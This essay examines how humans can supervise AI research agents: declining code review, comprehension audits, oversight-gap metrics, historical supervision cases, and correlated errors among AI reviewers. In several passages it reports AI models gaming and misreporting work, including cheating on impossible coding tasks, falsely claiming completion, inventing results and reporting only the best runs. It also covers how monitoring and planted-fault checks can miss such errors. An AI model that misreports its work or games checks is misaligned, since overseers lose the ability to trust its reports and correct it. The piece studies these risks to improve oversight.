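Some researchers at AI companies say they no longer read much of what agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues chose these quotes to support their argument, so the quotes don't show how common the experience is.

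For broader evidence, they counted human reviews in 2,135 public code collections from AI developers. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

| | Early 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that another person reviewed (no AI use detected) | about 80% | about 80% |
| Changes that another person reviewed (accounts submitting very many changes) | about 50% | under 30% |
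| Human comments per 1,000 lines (no AI use detected) | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines (AI use detected) | – | 1.4 |

Most code still gets a review, but people write only 46% as many comments per line as before. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. If both figures applied to the same contributors, the total number of comments would have risen by about 30%. They come from different groups, so this is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading a similar amount of attention over far more code.

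Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved, or that AI reviewers now make the simple remarks. The counts include automatically generated files, which people rarely comment on. Public projects may differ from the large companies' private work.

### Bainbridge's irony

Supervisors who read less of their agents' work may become worse at reading it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator is then badly prepared to step in when the system fails.

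Agents make this worse by repeatedly asking for approval, so people stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Automation bias adds to the problem, and people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

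There is some experimental evidence that people's skills suffer when they use AI. In 2026 Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading code and finding faults, and weren't significantly faster on average. Because the developers were learning something new, the results are relevant to training new supervisors, whom companies will need, but they don't show that experts forget what they already know.

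In the Atria Dawn project, a person diagnosed the problem or changed the method in about a third of the serious difficulties. Those people presumably learned to do this when they still ran most experiments themselves, and researchers could lose the skill if agents run the experiments instead. Von Braun's rule that engineers must keep their hands dirty was meant to preserve this kind of skill.

Automation could also help supervisors. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that agents leave much fuller records than human researchers do, and that handing routine work to agents could free people to check the rest. They add that a company might instead use that time to build more capable systems.

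### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to test whether anyone still understands the work. In their proposal, an audit would go like this:

1. Outside auditors with the technical knowledge of a specialist join the company for several months and follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases.
2. They choose a piece of work, either at random or because of a warning sign such as a drop in review comments. They study it without telling the people responsible.
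3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, so that there is little time to cram.
4. For about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find a file but not to answer a question. At least one person has to understand each important part.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. The team can appeal.
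6. After a fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures cost the unit its right to release anything.

Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field finds that hard.

In the proposal's invented example, a team has built a program, mostly with AI, that tests versions of a model and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens if a test stops early, he answers that the program leaves that run out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median from the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, so the team fails the audit, even though a second person had reviewed every change to the code.

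In a second example, an engineer defends a weak analysis, admits under questioning that he can't justify it, and passes the audit. The audit tests only whether people understand their work, so others have to check whether the work is right. It improves safety only if people who understand a system catch more of its faults. That is plausible, but Challenger was launched even though its engineers understood the O-rings.

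No AI company has tried these audits, and the calculations behind them are optimistic. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if nobody properly understands a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 1%. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, they need 35 audits. And if they wrongly fail one sound team in ten, 17 audits will produce at least one failure 83% of the time even at a company where everyone understands everything, so a single failure would be very weak evidence of a problem. To test whether the grades are consistent, Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which two auditors grade separately and aim to agree at least 90% of the time.

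The auditors would also have to be independent experts, who are scarce. Only a handful of companies could hire them, and those companies control access to the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators in, but neither has promised to have its staff's understanding tested. If the auditors are good, though, a director who can't read code could act on their grades. Apart from setting up the auditors' access, the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, which is a small amount of time for a large AI company.

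### Measuring the gap

Chan and colleagues propose metrics that companies could collect without examining anyone. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. This gap can grow even if people check as carefully as before, because agents produce more work and the decisions become more important.

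The easiest information to collect is how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what agents may do without permission. Companies could report some of this to governments confidentially, because competitors would also want to see it.

For a more demanding measure, the company takes faults that people have already found and works out who or what had reviewed the work, how serious each fault was and how long it went unnoticed. This comes closest to measuring whether review catches mistakes. But if people review the riskiest code most closely, that code may still contain the most faults, which will make review look useless. The method also can't count faults that nobody has found yet. Bodkin and colleagues add that none of these measures specifies a level at which a company would have to stop.

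Time records are much simpler, and a manager with no technical knowledge can read them. But an afternoon logged as "review" could mean that someone read the code carefully or approved two hundred requests in a row.

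## What the cases share and where AI research differs

A manager who reads those time records still needs another way to tell whether the work was any good. In the earlier cases, supervisors had up to five aids: an outcome check that a lay person could read, an independent expert, the raw records, some competence on their own side, and the power to stop the work.

| Case | Readable outcome check | Independent expert | Raw records | Competence | Power to stop | Did supervision work? |
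|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves and the atomic bomb | Yes, mostly late | Partly | Yes | In engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Marshall and the Saturn rockets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NASA and Challenger | Misleading | Overruled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The FAA and the 737 MAX | Only the crashes | No | Partly | Too little | Yes | No |
| Chilean hospitals after the reform | Yes | Partly | Partly | In management | Yes | Yes |
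| Bell Labs and Schön | Explained away | Explained away | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The SEC and Madoff | Not used | Doubted | Not used | Too little | Yes | No |
| Courts that convicted sub-postmasters | No | Rarely | No | No | Yes | No |
| The High Court on Horizon | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematicians and the Riemann proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents working towards a score | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
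| Agents writing two papers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (experts rejected both) |

The power to stop the work can't explain why some supervisors succeeded and others failed, because they all had it in some form, even if they could only acquit someone or refuse to accept a proof. Expertise doesn't explain it well either, since Challenger's managers and Schön's senior co-author were specialists and still failed, while Groves succeeded without knowing nuclear physics.

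Outcome checks and raw records mattered more than independent experts, because supervisors could dismiss the experts' warnings, as Marshall's managers did with their own engineers and the SEC did with Markopolos. In all five failures, supervisors either had no outcome check that worked before the harm was done or didn't use the one they had. In four of the five, the supervisors also lacked some of the records or never asked for them.

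Most of the successful supervisors relied on evidence that the specialists could not adjust in their own favor. Groves had the test explosion, for example, and the High Court had error logs that Fujitsu's engineers had written years earlier.

Challenger is the main exception. NASA had the records, the competence and the in-house experts, but it put the burden of proof on the engineers who objected. Groves is a partial exception in the other direction, because the decisive check on his project's outcome came very late.

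The table is weak evidence about causes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only 12 rows. The cases are also famous, so anyone rating them already knows how they ended. Knowing that a shuttle later exploded, for example, makes it easier to call the earlier safe landings misleading.

In all five failures, evidence that could have exposed the problem already existed, for example in Fujitsu's logs or Boeing's internal documents. The supervisors needed to obtain it and take it seriously. But research agents could make mistakes that nobody has noticed and that don't show up in any record.

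### Safety research that looks convincing and is wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect alignment research to contain many such mistakes. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to show that the next, more capable generation of AI is safe. They argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, people could end up with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

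The assessment is an estimate of how likely it is that the new system has no hidden goals. Producing it involves fuzzy tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour in the real world, or combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

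They give five reasons why mistakes would be harder to find in agents' alignment research than in people's:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that a human wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model that is taking it.
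3. Agents share weights, training methods and data, so they also share mistakes.
4. Agents produce far more research, which leaves more to check and more hidden connections between results.
5. The solution may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

Some of these reasons have better evidence than others. Wen's experiment, in which training a model on human approval made people accept more wrong answers, supports the first. The growing amount of code per human comment supports the fourth. The second and fifth are more speculative. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was close to unreadable, but Lean could check the theorem, and no comparable tool exists for checking a safety assessment.

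AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company documents showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Scientists usually correct their mistakes by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake delayed them but did no great harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) calls tasks with this risk "unsafe to verify".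 The closest parallel among the historical cases is the 737 MAX, where the first clear test of MCAS with ordinary pilots and a faulty sensor was a passenger flight that crashed.

A supervisor who knows about these problems could trust agents' results less. Some research would then be wasted, but that is much better than false confidence. However, the supervisor would have to know roughly how much less to trust the results, and correlated errors make that hard to judge.

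### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a piece of work. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of the errors (0.3³) get past all three.

Now suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to all of them, and that each reviewer still misses 30% overall. Each then misses 10 of the 80 visible errors in every 100, or 12.5%. The chance that all three miss a visible error is 0.125³, or about 0.2%. Together they miss

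20% + 80% × 0.2% ≈ 20.2%

This is more than seven times as many as before. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would still miss 30%.

A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce the share of missed errors only to about 20.0%. A much worse reviewer, who misses 60% of errors but is no more likely to miss those in the blind spot, would reduce it to about 12.1%. So a supervisor who already has a few good reviewers can catch more errors by adding a mediocre one who thinks differently than by adding another good one who thinks the same way.

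Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with whole papers. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all depend on one assumption. Suppose the odds start even and each paper doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. That is about fifty times higher, even if the papers contain no mistake other than trusting the assumption.

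AI reviewers do share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

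*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only about 91% of the time.

Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so the models may share an interpretation that most people reject rather than an outright mistake. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judging which of two answers is better. Ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Adding more reviewers therefore helps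 less with better models, but this doesn't make them worse reviewers, because they also make fewer errors.

Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting, but this correlation is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Much of this could arise without any shared flaw, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

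Reviewers that work in different ways can be much more independent. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Their system, which looks up cited papers and checks calculations with code, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, the most of any system. It found 80% of numerical errors, while Claude Code with detailed instructions found 91%, and there was almost no correlation between the errors each missed. If that holds generally, both would miss only about 2% of such errors.

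However, that comparison included only 45 numerical errors, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors with a definite location and a right answer. They did not test whether AI reviewers can notice a missing control or an experiment too small for its conclusion. Experts rejected the two agent-written conference papers largely for faults like these.

### Research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only check whether a number improved, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they must interpret results, but experiments and mathematics limit what they can reasonably believe. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can evaluate a claim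 only by thinking and arguing about it.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. Much alignment research is experimental, and he thinks its experiments are unusually easy to do because researchers can examine a model's internals and run tests at computer speed. He therefore expects AI to automate the experimental work first and then help people learn to judge the rest.

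He suggests, for example, that researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers catch them. These are versions of sandwiching and of the trials in which journals planted errors in papers.

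Carlsmith also wants people to evaluate the AI itself, not just its work. For example, they could study how it behaves on problems they can check to predict how it will behave on those they can't. He compares this to a detective who believes Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. As agents improve, passing the same checks may likewise become weaker evidence that their work is good.

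The 2026 results fit Carlsmith's classification fairly well, since agents did better with a score than without one. The experts who rejected the two agent-written papers could say what was wrong with them, which supports his view that people can judge experimental research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of their paper on the ten failures, Chen's team acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise and call their tests "only proxies" for how models behave in use.

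Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how far an AI's success on work people can check carries over to work they can't. People can't directly measure whether an AI that does well on easier tasks also does well on a task they can't judge. Carlsmith accepts that assembling the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that an AI as good as the best human researchers won't require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think this assembly could go badly wrong, because methods such as debate don't yet deal with correlated evidence.

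They largely agree on what to try next. Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments with tasks that only experts can judge, and with finished research that the agents haven't seen.

### Grading how an agent investigates

Wentworth and others worry that people can't train AI to do research they don't know how to do themselves. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Clymer (2025) responds by proposing a process check, in which agents are graded on how they investigate a question and how accurately they report what they find. Graders would ask, for example, whether an agent changed its mind when the evidence required it, and whether it identified the important uncertainties.

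Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, so that graders don't reward agents for agreeing with them. Clymer suggests asking how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers could then put harder questions to several of these agents, which would research and debate the answer. He compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who help a stone along the right path without placing it on the target.

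Clymer would first test whether this works by withholding research from 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it the agents could discover. He also requires that the agents already be roughly as earnest as human researchers and stay that way as the work gets harder. Ensuring this is itself an unsolved problem in alignment research.

A critic who replied to the post thinks Clymer underestimates how hard the graders' job is. The feared "slop" is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work, and the critic finds that correcting a language model's mathematics can take longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer answers that agents trained to look for subtle problems will find them to the extent that human graders do. This answer depends on the graders noticing the problems, which the critic doubts.

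The critics also object that an AI may be able to tell whether it is doing original research or a task that people know how to evaluate. Its good behaviour on tasks people can evaluate would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in original research. Restricting what the AI knows might prevent this, but could also make it a worse researcher.

The study of the two conference papers was a small version of Clymer's test, since the agents had not seen the original research. They failed, which shows that the test is hard enough to be informative. The result doesn't refute Clymer, because nobody had trained the agents in the way he proposes.

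### What a supervisor can do with an AI specialist

Supervising AI has some advantages over supervising people. A supervisor can rerun an agent's work, which nobody could do with Schön's broken devices. In Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), the economist Zhu Chen describes splitting her research into seven steps for different AI agents. The system produces the full code for each study, so she can rerun it on the original data and check that the results match the report, a step she considers indispensable.

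Rerunning the code shows where the numbers came from, but not whether the analysis was sensible. Another economist told the newspaper that he had looked through almost all of a Zurich team's 200-plus AI-written papers and would have rejected most of them. Tests of the assumptions behind their methods were often missing or done only for show.

A supervisor can also copy an agent and change one thing. For example, the supervisor might tell only one copy that the client hopes for a positive result. Any difference in the copies' conclusions would then be a warning. Nobody could repeat the Challenger teleconference without Marshall's objections to find out what Thiokol would have recommended. But agreement between copies is poor evidence that they are right, because copies of one model have more in common than Kohli's nine judges did.

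Complete logs also help supervisors catch misreported results. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues found that two research agents had invented results when experiments went badly, and had repeated an experiment and reported only the best outcome. Finding this took a lot of detective work, and Shah wants AI tools to log everything they tried. A supervisor who knows little about the subject could then check whether the log contains more experiments than the report mentions. But this only works if developers keep the logs and let outsiders see them, and many don't.

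Finally, a supervisor can mix problems with known answers into an agent's ordinary work, or plant faults to test the reviewers. These tests measure how much wrong work is rejected and how much right work is rejected by mistake, which supervisors of people rarely know. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted faults, their true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. The supervisor can repeat the test for each new model.

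However, a test with planted faults includes only errors that somebody thought to plant. If nobody involved can detect 20% of an agent's real errors, none of those errors will be in the test, and the reviewers will look better than they are.

### When there is no human expert to ask

The historical supervisors could also consult independent human experts. Groves could ask DuPont's engineers about a reactor, and the sub-postmasters' lawyers could hire Jason Coyne to read Fujitsu's logs. If AI systems become better than all humans at some kind of research, the only independent expert available may be another AI system.

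An AI judge might not be very independent of the AI systems it evaluates. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), human experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems. An AI judge did the opposite, giving the human reviews a rating of 310 and those by GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. This result comes from one judge and one kind of writing, and the judge agreed better with experts about whether a review covered the right papers. But a supervisor who used it to choose between a human's review and an AI's would usually have chosen the wrong one.

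Carlsmith answers that researchers first need AI that matches the best human researchers, not AI that surpasses them. The best human researchers should in principle be able to judge that AI's output. He admits that human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, and that they usually have better reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying than that an AI is.

He is less confident about what comes afterwards. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could break the task into parts and listen to AI systems debate it. Today's string theorists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman research.

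Without a human expert, a proof assistant could still check a proof, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended claim. People could also still wait to see whether a prediction comes true, but if the prediction is that a new AI system will be safe, waiting could be disastrous.
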